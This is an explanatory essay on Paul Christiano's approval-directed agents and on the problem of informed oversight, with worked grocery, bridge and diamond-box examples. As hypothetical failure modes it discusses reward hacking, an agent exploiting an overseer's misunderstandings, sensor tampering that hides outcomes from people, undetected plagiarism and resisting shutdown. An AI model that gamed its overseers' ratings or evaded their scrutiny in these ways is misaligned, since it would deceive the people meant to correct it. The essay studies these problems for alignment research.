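# Approval-directed agents and the requirement that the overseer's approval be informed

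## Agents that take the action an overseer would rate highest

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects a human overseer would rate highest. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as their operators intend, proposed the design in December 2014 as an alternative to systems that pursue a goal.

Christiano's proposal resembles the now routine practice of training language models on human ratings, but he wanted the system to follow the score a person would give after thinking about the action at length and understanding the situation. A raw rating, the score a person actually gives, may be hasty or ignorant.

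### Some terms from machine learning

An agent is a system that takes a series of actions in pursuit of some objective. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns what the agent observes into what it does next. In reinforcement learning, developers train the policy instead of writing it by hand. They let the agent try things, give the results a numerical score called the reward, and adjust the policy so that high-reward behaviour becomes more common.

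In a computer game, the reward can be the score. For a task like giving good advice, nobody knows how to write a program that scores the agent's work, so developers ask people to rate or compare samples of it. They can then train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. The term "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) covers both this method and the simpler one of using the raters' scores directly as the reward.

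Any reward can fail to capture what its designers wanted. A learner may then earn a high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it, which is called reward hacking. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, gives the example of a learner rewarded for its score in a video game. If it finds a glitch that yields enormous scores, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that the programmers care about. The problem gets worse as learners become more capable, because they get better at finding loopholes.

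### The decision rule

Christiano's essay survives in full as *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles. It describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

Write R(a) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give to action a after that consideration. Arthur's rule is then:

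choose a to maximise E[R(a)]

The E stands for an expected value, an average weighted by probability. Arthur needs it because it is usually unsure what Hugh would say. A goal-directed agent follows a different rule. Its designers give it a utility function U, which assigns a value to every possible outcome o, and the agent works out for itself how likely each outcome is to follow from each action:

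choose a to maximise Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Suppose the task is to buy a family's weekly groceries cheaply. The designers of a goal-directed shopper might define U as the value of a full basket minus its price. The shopper then searches for ways to increase U, and may discover that it can open a new account under an invented name every week to get the first-order discount. U doesn't penalize this unless a designer anticipated it. An approval-directed shopper would find the same trick, but would consider how Hugh would rate "open an account in a false name". If Hugh would rate it badly, the shopper does something else, even though nobody wrote a rule about accounts.

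Consequences still matter under Christiano's rule, because he advises Hugh to rate one action above another when Hugh expects it to turn out better. But Hugh's forecast determines the rating, and the agent uses its own forecasts only to help predict that rating. In the follow-up post *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that this makes R much easier to define than U. Judging a whole future might require wisdom that humanity does not yet have, but an overseer who knows what the agent knows can judge an action well enough to guide the agent.

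Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully, because Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if Arthur drives across, and believes Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh can prevent this by giving high ratings only to actions that were sensible given the information Arthur had. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes. If, say, a fatal crossing earns 0, a safe crossing 1 and needless caution 0.995, then crossing still averages 0.99 but staying put averages slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur waits. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

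How Arthur would make its estimates depends on what AI turns out to be like, and in 2014 Christiano sketched some cases. In the easy case, the system can assign probabilities to ordinary sentences, so Arthur could ask it what Hugh would answer after a few hours' thought. At the other extreme, the system handles only exact mathematical statements, so Hugh's considered approval would need a formal definition. Christiano also considered a system that learns from examples, which is the version closest to what developers later built. Hugh rates some actions, and Arthur generalises to the rest. Christiano was less comfortable with this version and wrote that he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

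### The lesser of two abilities

Arthur's actions get higher ratings than any other procedure's would, but they need not be the best actions. In chess, Arthur should play moves that are actually good, but under this rule it plays moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano writes in the 2014 essay that the quality of the decisions cannot exceed the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both. If the approval-directed shopper learns of an obscure wholesaler with better food at lower prices, but Hugh would distrust it even after thinking it over, the shopper keeps buying the family's vegetables at the supermarket.

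Hugh gains from using Arthur instead of doing the shopping himself, partly because Arthur predicts Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't have to give them. One Hugh can therefore oversee many agents at once while he does something else. The imagined Hugh can also spend far longer on a single decision than would ever be worthwhile in practice.

Instead of rating the final chess move, Hugh might also rate each of Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and each benefits from Hugh's careful thought, Christiano expects that the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. This is the most ambitious of his reasons, and it rests on the assumption that many small steps that each look sensible to Hugh add up to good play. Christiano makes the same assumption elsewhere in the essay, on the condition that Hugh is coherent, but does not prove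 it.

The imagined Hugh may also have powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight. Arthur itself, or an earlier version of it, could be one of the assistants. This would let the overseer and the agent improve together, which is the part of the plan that mattered most for Christiano's later work. People start with a weak agent and an ordinary human overseer, then use the agent to make the overseer more capable before moving on to a stronger agent. The overseer never has to match the agent's speed. In a later post that Arbital also carries, Christiano thinks it would be fine for a person to need a few days to evaluate a decision that an AI system makes in a few seconds.

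Some of these replies fail when Hugh is a real person rather than a hypothetical one. An agent that learns from actual ratings learns from people who have limited time and must be paid for it. Christiano acknowledged this limit in the 2015 follow-up, where he supposed that real overseers might get about a week with their AI assistants and left open whether that would be enough.

### Claimed advantages

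Christiano expected approval-direction to be easier to define than goal-direction and more robust to mistakes, including design decisions that nobody can later undo. An agent with the wrong goal may never correct it, because it sees nothing wrong when it judges by that goal. The same could happen with a faulty theory of rational choice or bad starting assumptions about the world. Designers of an approval-directed agent commit to very few such decisions. When something unforeseen comes up, the agent does what the overseer would approve of then, even if that means repairing its own reasoning or appointing a different overseer. It also has no built-in interest in staying as it is. Whether it remains approval-directed depends on how the overseer would rate changes to its design.

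Approval-directed agents defer to correction for much the same reason. In a 2015 post, Christiano considers an agent whose user has firmly told it to switch off, but which believes it could serve the user better by continuing. A system that maximises some measure of good service has a reason to resist. An approval-directed agent shuts down if the user would rate that above continuing, as the user normally would. Christiano grants that a reasoner should perhaps recognise for itself that its thinking may be flawed. Approval-direction does not explain how it could, and in his words "it just defers the problem to the human overseer."

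Christiano's most testable claim, made in the 2014 essay, is that approval-direction seems to "fail gracefully" when the overseer does a poor job. If the overseer, Hugh, were extremely apathetic and evaluated proposed actions only superficially, Christiano predicts that the agent would not aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values; "it would just behave lackadaisically." He adds that people would quickly notice the mistake, unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that concealed it. By contrast, he expects an agent with a misspecified goal to work against its users and to have a motive for hiding the problem from them.

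So careless rating should produce visibly careless work, but the essay itself contains a reason to doubt this. Christiano remarks that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take those actions. An apathetic Hugh misunderstands a great deal. If he only glances at the total on the grocery bill, the highest-rated shopping trip may be one that leaves half the list at the shop, and he could miss the omission without ever having deliberately approved of concealment. The prediction is most plausible for an agent that searches only a little, because a thorough search for the highest-rated action also tends to find actions that Hugh wrongly rates highly.

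Christiano's answer was to make the agent's internal reasoning approval-directed too. Arthur would choose each step of its reasoning because Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh would not approve of a step meant to find errors in his ratings. Working out what Hugh approves of is itself a computation, so at some level the machine must just execute instructions. Christiano hoped that the agent would have no hidden goals above that level. He thought the most important question for follow-up research was probably whether anyone could realistically build such an agent.

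### From 2009 to 2016

The idea of training an agent on human approval predates Christiano's essay. Taylor and colleagues cite TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, as an early example. In TAMER, a person rates the learner's actions as it acts, and the learner "myopically pursues short-term human approval", meaning that it seeks a good rating for its current action and does not plan for later ratings. TAMER uses the ratings a trainer actually gives, and Christiano added the idea of using the rating the trainer would give under better conditions.

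Paul Christiano posted *Approval-directed agents* on 1 December 2014. In *Recent AI safety work* he listed it under the heading of useful agents without goals, along with two companion pieces, one on bootstrapping from weaker to stronger overseers and one on the relation between optimisation and goals. At the time he doubted that a blind search, which tries many candidate systems and keeps those that behave well, could produce an approval-directed agent, because it gives the designer little control over what goes on inside the system. In a note he later added to the essay, he accepted that powerful search methods, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, could probably produce such agents, and he made that setting his main priority.

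*Abstract approval-direction* followed on 28 November 2015. In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned the rule into a reinforcement learning procedure. The system usually acts on its own, but occasionally it instead sends a description of its proposed action to a human operator, who scores the proposal with the help of as many AI assistants as she needs. The learner trains to propose actions that she would score highly if she looked at them. Christiano stressed that a programmer could write this code right away, though he did not expect it to perform well in most domains.

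Paul Christiano came to treat approval-directed agents as one member of a wider family, which he called act-based agents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, suggested the name. The family includes imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. All of them serve the user's short-term preferences about what to do next, rather than a goal for how the world should end up. Their shared drawback, Christiano writes in his Arbital post, is that "they only have as much foresight as the user." He thought they also shared a strength, because even a very rough model of humans is enough to predict that the user would not approve of being killed, so a system that starts with a mediocre model should still ask before it does anything drastic, and can improve from there.

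Yudkowsky was not persuaded. By Christiano's account, he worried that a system might learn a simple generalisation, such as that humans approve of whatever maximises expected utility, combine it with a slightly wrong notion of utility, and then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, and that a capable learner should notice the mistake. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same post, suggested that a roughly right model of approval may well be enough if the agent chooses among actions people ordinarily take. If it instead searches every possible action for the highest predicted approval, it can choose a strange one that the model happens to overrate. This is a problem for the 2014 rule, which tells Arthur to take the highest-rated action. The problem is less serious if the set of actions is small and familiar, or if the overseer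 can recognise the strange cases.

Christiano next wrote about whether an overseer can spot them. He published a post on learning algorithms for approval-directed agents on 21 February 2016 and *The Informed Oversight Problem* on 1 April, according to the reference list in the MIRI agenda. Taylor and colleagues took up the problem in that agenda. Approval-direction relies on a key assumption, they wrote, that a smarter agent with time to deliberate can adequately oversee a simpler one, and they doubted that this holds in general. Their example is a program that writes novels. The program may be much less intelligent than its human judge and still copy an existing book, rewording it enough that the judge cannot tell.

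## What "considered at length" asks of the overseer

Reflective approval, written R(a) in Christiano's 2014 rule, is the rating an overseer would give an action after considering it at length. It can differ a good deal from a raw rating.

Suppose the grocery agent proposes replacing the family's fresh vegetables with tins at 60% off. Hugh, just home from work, sees the discount and rates the proposal 0.8. If he had thought about it for a few hours, he would have remembered that his children refuse to eat tinned vegetables, and rated it 0.2. The 0.8 is his raw rating and the 0.2 is his reflective approval. An agent that learns to predict Hugh's after-work ratings will forecast something close to 0.8 and order the tins. More of these ratings would make it more confident in that forecast, but no better at predicting his reflective approval.

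Raw ratings also depend on when and how people are asked. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a hypothetical agent that learns its values by asking people questions. The agent could influence the answers by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they were tired or unusually alert, or wording its questions ambiguously. So Hugh has no single raw rating of the tins until somebody decides when and how he gives it, and his reflective approval likewise depends on the conditions in which he reflects.

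If Hugh never does the reflecting, Arthur has to estimate where it would have led him. People sometimes treat their own opinions this way. *Whose expected value?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes someone who thinks a charitable project looks great but is unsure what an ideal agent who had thought of every consideration would conclude. Under the principle the essay calls Ideal Reflection, people should match their expectations to their best guess about the ideal agent's. Arthur does something similar, but its ideal judge is only Hugh with more time and a better grasp of the situation.

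### Three ways to specify reflective approval

The three kinds of AI system that Christiano considered in his 2014 essay on Arbital each leave something about this rating undefined.

If the system can handle ordinary sentences, the programmer asks it how Hugh would rate action a from 0 to 1 if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. To appoint a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to change the wording of the question.

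This version relies on the system to interpret the question sensibly. "Understood the current situation" could mean that Hugh has read a one-page summary, or that he knows everything Arthur knows. He might be alone, or able to phone an expert. The few hours start only once he understands the situation, and for a complicated decision, reaching that point could take far longer than the rating itself.

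If the system handles only exact statements, such as "algorithm A returns output y on input x", the programmer has to write out Hugh's reflection as a computation. Christiano (2012) had attempted something similar in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which tried to make precise the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion of describing what is good indirectly, by describing how to find out what is good. Christiano defined a person's values as whatever a simulated copy of that person would settle on after deliberating for a very long time with vast resources. He did not think this was an adequate solution, but as far as he knew it was the first precisely specified goal that was not obviously terrible.

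Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* contains a construction that asks less of the person. Someone receives a question Q and spends a few days on it, with a computer, friends to consult and an oracle J. The oracle instantly answers any other question with that person's own considered judgment about it. Write H(Q, J) for the answer the person finally gives. Then J captures the person's considered judgment if

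J(Q) = H(Q, J) for every question Q

In other words, the person can consult all their considered answers, think for a few more days, and still not want to change any of them. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that certain functions map at least one point to itself, shows that such a J exists if its answers can be partly random.

Christiano illustrates the idea with chess. To find out whether White can force a win, the person asks J about each position that White could move to. If White wins from any of them, White wins from the original position. If the game is already over, the person can answer without asking J. No single question takes more than a few days, but together the answers amount to a complete analysis of chess, so the definition draws on far more reflection than fits in one session.

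The equation can also have bad solutions. In Christiano's example, an answer V spreads like a virus because anyone who reads V responds to their own question by writing V. An oracle that always returned V would satisfy the equation, although nobody had considered anything. He thought this extreme case unlikely, because people can answer some questions without the oracle's help, and he hoped that very careful checking would catch subtler versions. But the equation does not single out the good solution. It also takes the person and their surroundings as given, and a system that handles only exact statements would need a mathematical description of both.

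If the system learns from examples, it relies on ratings that Hugh can enter for any action at any time. Christiano notes that a clever enough Arthur will learn that "approval" means whatever Hugh later types in. That rating reflects long consideration only if Hugh considers the action at length before typing, and nothing in the learning procedure makes him do so. Christiano suggests that the programmers could also supply general facts about approval, which would move this version closer to an explicit definition.

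Examples also leave open how to generalise. Christiano encountered this problem when working out how to train a predictor to give considered judgments. If the training questions are random strings, nearly all are gibberish, and a predictor could get 99.999% of them right while failing on every question that makes sense. He therefore proposed training on the kinds of question the system would actually face.

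### Why an action should be easier to judge than a future

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* applies reflection to whole worlds. The utility U of a world w is how good one would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection, and a powerful AI system should take whichever action makes the expected value of U as large as possible. In *Abstract approval-direction*, the 2015 post on Arbital, Christiano compared this with rating actions upon reflection. Both definitions contain the word "reflection", but he argued that they need very different amounts of it. His argument has four premises:

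1. To say how good a whole future is, people would need extreme reflection. They would have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become much wiser, and settle what kind of society they want.
2. To guide an agent's choice of action, a rating only has to favour the action that is best given what the agent knows and how long it has to think.
3. An overseer who has at least the agent's evidence, and thinks for at least as long, can give such a rating.
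4. People can get into that position without outlandish amounts of reflection, with AI systems to help them.

It follows that judging actions takes far less reflection than judging futures, and little enough that people could really do it.

Christiano gives the example of an AI system choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. With enough reflection, people could find out which one, but for the system to choose well, they only need to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the system knows. If they think for at least as long as the system does, with at least as much evidence, a system that predicts their verdict does as well as one that predicts where the diamond is.

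Few systems need to rank every possible future, which would take extreme reflection. A program that plans delivery routes, for example, has a goal but never has to compare civilisations. Christiano said in 2014 that an overseer able to evaluate the entire future of the universe was probably overkill for the agents people would build soon. His comparison is therefore strongest against a powerful agent that pursues people's considered values over the whole future. Approval-direction saves much less reflection when the alternative is a system with a small, bounded task, though a badly specified small task still has loopholes.

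An overseer who knows everything the agent knows may still have to judge which outcomes are better. This doesn't come up in the diamond example, because everyone agrees that the diamond is worth having and the overseer is uncertain only about the facts. But suppose Arthur advises a water board and proposes flooding a valley to make a reservoir. Even if Hugh has the same engineering reports and rainfall forecasts as Arthur, he still has to weigh the loss of a village against a century of water supply, and more evidence about the dam won't settle that. He can't rate the proposal without forming some view about which long-term outcomes are better.

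Christiano's partial answer is that an action can leave a question open. He notes that nobody can work out the exact mass of Mars by considered judgment without data, but a machine asking what to do could get the answer "an experiment". Similarly, Hugh could give his highest rating to a plan that meets the town's needs for ten years and leaves the valley dry. This works well while postponing the decision has few drawbacks. Once the water board has to build or go without, Hugh must judge part of the future, though a far smaller part than a definition of U would have to cover.

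An overseer with enough time and evidence might still give a bad rating. Christiano considers a four-year-old who uses the considered-judgment procedure to answer questions about political economy. He expects the result to be no better than the child's first reaction, because the child would not know what to ask. Adults can ask how they should approach a question, and he thinks there is a good chance that this takes them past a threshold beyond which more thinking reliably leads to better answers. His best evidence is chess, where an adult using the procedure would probably play perfectly and the child would still play terribly. The evidence for a threshold is weaker for decisions like whether to flood a valley, which don't have exact rules or a clear way to break them into smaller questions. Even if no threshold exists, Christiano thinks considered judgment is probably still much wiser than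 people's ordinary judgment.

"At least as long" is also ambiguous when the agent is a computer, because it could refer to time or to the amount of reasoning. A fast machine might do more reasoning in a minute than a person does in a month. If Hugh has to match the amount of reasoning, the few hours could turn into years. He could shorten that time by relying on other machines, which is why Christiano's argument depends so heavily on AI assistance.

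### Values that change during reflection

Christiano himself raised one objection to long reflection in his 2014 essay. People who ask what they would say after thinking for a very long time may get a surprising answer, because their priorities could change as they think or when they discover that they are inside a thought experiment. They might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He thought this problem was particularly severe for his 2012 formalization, where the simulated person deliberates for so long.

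Christiano replied that the reflection should be kept short. A few hours of thought is close enough to real life that he did not expect Hugh's values or beliefs to drift far from reality. Short periods are also easier to predict and give Hugh less time to pursue lines of thought that nobody anticipated. Christiano suspected that one could even specify a few hours at a desk "under completely normal conditions".

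This prevents most of the drift, but a Hugh with the computers, assistants and hindsight that Christiano also allowed him is not at his desk under normal conditions. It is not obvious that the overseer can be ordinary enough for people to trust that his values have not shifted and also well enough equipped to follow a far more capable agent.

Christiano planned to strengthen the overseer and the agent together. He expected this to reach the desired end point if the early overseers approve of more powerful successors and can recognise which changes are improvements. In his account, the overseer changes but keeps the same values. The objection is that a great deal of reflection might change those values. Small steps make each change easier to inspect, but a long series of changes, each acceptable to the overseer before it, could still end somewhere the original Hugh would have refused to go.

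Reflection is meant to change some judgments, and Hugh was right to lower his rating of the tins. But the overseer still needs a way to tell whether reflection has corrected a mistake or merely replaced one set of priorities with another. Moral philosophers had been arguing about a version of this problem for decades.

### Ideal advisors in ethics

Several philosophers have tried to explain what is right or good in terms of what an idealised person would approve of or want. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, and is impartial, calm and consistent. In 1979 Richard Brandt tested desires by asking whether they would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person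 would want their actual self to want. In his example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

AI researchers knew of these theories before Christiano wrote about approval. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) surveys evidence that human values are complex and hard to specify, and recommends "ideal preference" theories as a promising approach to machine ethics. Railton's version is the closest to Christiano's, because the informed Lonnie advises someone who remains in the ordinary situation, much as Hugh rates what Arthur should do with the information Arthur has.

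David Sobel objected in 1994 that no single advisor could be fully informed about every life a person might lead. To compare the lives fairly, the advisor would have to know what each is like from the inside. But someone who has known many ways of life cannot experience a sheltered life the way someone who has known nothing else does. If the advisor lives the lives in sequence, the order may affect how each seems. Sobel also suggested that a vastly improved self might regard the actual self's life as hardly worth living, as people sometimes regard life after severe brain damage.

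Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that so much information would change a person's character as well as their knowledge. The original person could then reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should determine what is good for them.

Most of these objections have little force when the idealisation lasts only a few hours. Hugh doesn't have to rank every life he could lead, so he doesn't need to know what living each one is like. After an afternoon of thought he is still much the same person, with no reason to despise his earlier self and as good a claim as anyone to speak for him. Christiano also needs less from his idealised judge than the philosophers needed from theirs. A theory of what a person's good consists in fails if the fully informed advisor wants the wrong thing in even one case. Hugh's approval only has to guide an agent well enough, and a later overseer can correct some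 mistakes.

Sobel's point about inside knowledge still matters for some actions. If Arthur arranges care for someone with a disability that Hugh has never had, Hugh may not learn from a few hours of reading what it would be like to live with that arrangement. Rosati's objection applies again if "understood the current situation" means that Hugh has learned everything a much more capable machine knows, because learning that much could change him more than years of ordinary life would.

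The objection about order is stronger in the shorter version. An advisor with unlimited time can review the evidence again in a different order and check whether the verdict changes. Hugh has one afternoon, so somebody must choose what he reads and in what order. He may rate the reservoir differently if he sees the photographs of the village before the rainfall forecasts rather than after. He would reach either rating after a few hours of thought, so "considered at length" doesn't specify which one to use.

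### From imagined reflection to real reflection

The designers of an approval-directed agent therefore have to specify what "at length" means, or the agent has to learn it. This weakens the claim that approval is much easier to define than human goals. Researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour need a model of human error to avoid mistaking blunders for preferences. Similarly, an agent that predicts what Hugh would say after reflection needs a model of the present Hugh and a standard for what counts as reflecting well.

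Christiano accepted in the 2015 post that a formal definition of approval requires definitions of both "the user" and "upon reflection". He called defining "upon reflection" a tricky philosophical problem, and argued that designers of goal-directed agents must solve or dodge it too. If he is right, the problem is no reason to prefer goal-directed agents, but it remains unsolved for approval-directed ones. He was not optimistic about treating a person as an imperfect rational agent and inferring what they really want. He thought it more promising to specify an explicit process of reflection based directly on how people behave.

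An agent might avoid modelling Hugh's mind by learning to imitate the ratings he gives after reflection, but somebody would have to do the reflecting to produce example ratings. Christiano's preferred approach in 2015 was supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with the answers it should give. People choose a real overseer, have that person reflect on some of the AI system's proposed actions in a real setting, and train the system on the resulting ratings. The chosen overseer and the actual procedure replace definitions of "the user" and "reflection". Christiano thought this turned the approach from something "very speculative" into "something we could literally build today".

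Many of the imagined Hugh's advantages disappear with this change, and even the week or so of reflection that Christiano now had in mind is a long time to spend on each rating. At a week each, 10,000 ratings would take one person about 200 years, allowing 50 working weeks a year. Prediction can reduce the work. In the considered-judgment scheme, the machine asks the person for help with 1% of questions and predicts the answers to the rest, but somebody still has to do the work on that 1%.

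The change also narrows the gap between reflective approval and a raw rating. The system learns from the raw ratings people enter, which amount to reflective approval only to the extent that the raters have had the time and help to think. If the programmers cut the week to a minute, the learning algorithm would be the same, but it would learn to predict hasty judgements.

A week of thought also does not guarantee that the overseer understands the action. In 2015 Christiano called it "a big open question" whether this limited reflection could inform people well enough to evaluate an AI system's decisions. He was also unsure whether AI assistants could help them understand everything the system understands.

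## Why the overseer must know what the agent knows

An overseer who thinks about an action for a week may still not learn a fact that only the agent has come across. Christiano therefore put a second condition on the rating. He wrote in the 2015 post on Arbital that to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, he would need to know everything the system knows, "and nothing more". A rating meets this condition, and is called informed approval, when the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows about the action.

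The overseer, Hugh, needs to know what the agent knows and nothing more. If the agent doesn't know how an action will turn out, Hugh doesn't need to know either. It usually does no harm if he knows more than the agent. But the more capable the agent is, the more Hugh has to know. He may know enough to supervise a shopping program but far too little to supervise a program that designs drugs.

### Haste and ignorance

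Hugh already knew that his children refuse to eat the tinned vegetables, so when he came home from work and rated the vegetables 0.8, he was informed but hasty.

Suppose instead that the children love tinned vegetables, but the agent has read a notice recalling this brand because some tins contain broken glass. Hugh hasn't seen the notice. Even after a week of comparing prices and planning meals, he would still rate the purchase at 0.8, probably with more confidence than before. If he saw the notice, he would drop the rating to 0 within seconds.

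*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more serious case of ignorance. Developers train a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show, then use it to search for plans that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these plans tamper with the cameras. The prediction model may in some sense "know" about the tampering, but the footage doesn't show it, so people can study the footage for as long as they like and still miss the fact that would change their minds.

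A patient overseer is often better informed than a hasty one because he has time to look things up, but he has to suspect that there is something to look for. The agent may also have learned what it knows in a way that he can't easily repeat, for example by finding patterns in millions of sales records.

### Two boxes and a diamond

Christiano uses an example with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond, to show how much knowledge is enough. Suppose the agent's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A, and Hugh's rating of each box is the probability he assigns to the diamond being there. The agent predicts these ratings and takes the box with the higher expected rating.

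If Hugh has the same evidence as the agent, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and the agent takes A. If Hugh has looked inside the boxes, he rates the box with the diamond 1 and the other 0. The agent assigns a 70% chance to his having seen the diamond in A, so the expected rating of A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and the agent again takes A.

Now suppose Hugh lacks the agent's evidence and thinks A has only a 40% chance. He rates A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. An agent that correctly predicts these ratings takes B, even though its own evidence favours A.

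| What Hugh knows | Expected rating of A | Expected rating of B | Agent takes | Chance of the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same as the agent | 0.7 | 0.3 | A | 70% |
| Where the diamond is | 0.7 | 0.3 | A | 70% |
| Less than the agent | 0.4 | 0.6 | B | 30% |

Only the ignorant Hugh leads the agent to the wrong box, though he doesn't always do so. If he thought A had a 55% chance, he would still rate it above B, and the agent would choose correctly. Ignorance matters when it changes which action Hugh rates highest, and he can't check whether it has without the evidence he is missing.

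### The general result

Christiano generalized the argument in *Adequate oversight*, a post from February 2016. Let U(a) be how good action a really is by Hugh's standards, and let e be the agent's evidence. Hugh also has e, and perhaps further evidence h, so in probability terms his evidence refines the agent's.

Hugh rates each action with his best estimate of its value, given everything he knows:

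R(a) = E_H[U(a) | e, h]

The subscript H means that Hugh calculates this average using his own beliefs, and the vertical bar means "given". The agent wants the action with the highest expected rating, but it doesn't know h. It therefore considers each thing Hugh might know, works out the rating he would then give, and weights that rating by how likely it thinks that case is:

E_A[R(a) | e] = Σₕ P_A(h | e) · E_H[U(a) | e, h]

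Now suppose that Hugh and the agent share a prior, meaning that they had the same beliefs before either of them saw any evidence. The subscripts then make no difference, and a standard rule of probability, the law of total expectation, simplifies the sum:

Σₕ P(h | e) · E[U(a) | e, h] = E[U(a) | e]

The right-hand side is the agent's own best estimate of how good the action is. So an agent that cares only about Hugh's rating makes the same choice as one that shares Hugh's values and acts on its own evidence.

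If Hugh can read a detector that points to the correct box 80% of the time, and the agent can't, the case falls between the first two rows of the table. On the agent's evidence, the detector has a 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 chance of pointing to A, in which case Hugh would rate A at about 0.90. It has a 0.38 chance of pointing to B, in which case he would rate A at about 0.37. His average rating is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.37, or about 0.70 again. Hugh's extra evidence changes the rating he gives on a particular occasion but not the rating the agent should expect.

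This simplification fails if Hugh lacks e. His ratings are then E[U(a) | h], which omit something the agent knows, and averaging over h doesn't recover it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition more compactly by requiring the rating to be an "efficient estimate" of the action's value relative to the agent. Roughly, the agent must be unable to predict whether the rating will be too high or too low. In the third row of the table, the agent can predict that Hugh will overrate B.

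### When the priors differ

A human being and a trained neural network will not share a prior. Even with identical evidence, they may disagree about how much it supports each conclusion. The agent then uses its own beliefs to guess what Hugh has found out, but Hugh's beliefs about whatever remains uncertain. Its expected rating differs from its own best estimate by

Σₕ P_A(h | e) · (E_H[U(a) | e, h] − E_A[U(a) | e, h])

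The term in brackets is the disagreement that would remain if both of them knew everything Hugh knows. The more Hugh knows, the smaller it tends to be.

Suppose Hugh and the agent examine the same scratches on the boxes, and the agent concludes that A has a 70% chance of holding the diamond while Hugh concludes 40%. If Hugh has no other evidence, the agent expects him to rate A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, so it takes B. If Hugh also has the 80% detector, he will rate A at about 0.73 when it points to A and 0.14 when it points to B. The agent's own 70% estimate gives those readings probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38, so it expects a rating of about 0.505 for A and slightly prefers A. If Hugh can see the diamond, the disagreement about the scratches no longer matters, and the agent expects a rating of 0.7 for A.

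The remaining mismatch may not be a fault. Christiano notes in the 2015 post on Arbital that an approval-directed agent would do what the overseer thinks best, rather than try to make future AI systems keep its own prior. If Hugh has weighed the same scratches and thinks the diamond is probably in B, he presumably wants the agent to take B. But this deference has a drawback if the agent has learned from thousands of boxes what scratches usually mean, because Hugh may have seen the same scratches without knowing everything the agent knows about them.

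### What Hugh's numbers have to mean

The derivation also assumes that Hugh rates an action by estimating how good it is. In the bridge example from Christiano's 2014 essay, Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, but Arthur, the agent, does not. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, he breaks this assumption, and his extra knowledge does harm.

The overseer's rating indicates only which action is best, not how much better it is than the others. Arthur therefore maximises its chance of choosing the best action, so it crosses the bridge at a 1% risk of collapse and would still cross at 49%.

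If the ratings reflect the stakes (1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for waiting and 0 for a collapse), Arthur waits. If an inspection reduced the risk to 0.1%, crossing would have an average rating of 0.999 and Arthur would cross. The rating for waiting sets the highest risk Arthur will accept, which here is 0.5%.

These ratings need more precision than people usually give. Someone who rates in steps of 0.1 has to round 0.995 up to 1 or down to 0.9. If he rounds up, Arthur never crosses while there is any risk. If he rounds down, Arthur accepts a risk of almost 10%.

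Christiano's other remedy, rating actions by what was sensible given what Arthur knew, avoids this problem. Hugh then gives crossing a low rating even if he knows that the bridge is sound, and Arthur can predict the rating because it no longer depends on anything that only Hugh knows. But Hugh now has to know what Arthur does and doesn't know. Christiano writes on Arbital that rating well is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

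In the 2015 post, Christiano applies the same standard to an extreme case borrowed from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an agent considers taking its user's brain apart to learn everything in it. He argues that the user should approve only if the agent itself has enough justified confidence and the matter is urgent enough to warrant such a drastic step, so an agent that is right by luck should get a low rating. It isn't enough for the user to decide, on reflection, that the agent is practically perfect and should go ahead.

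Christiano adds that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even when Arthur correctly predicts what he wants. Arthur will then also ask when its prediction is wrong and it doesn't realise this.

### Reasoners who have to work things out

The ideal reasoners in the derivation see every consequence of their evidence at once, so if Hugh has seen everything the agent has seen, he knows everything it knows. Real people and machines have to work the consequences out, and while choosing an action the agent may think of something Hugh doesn't.

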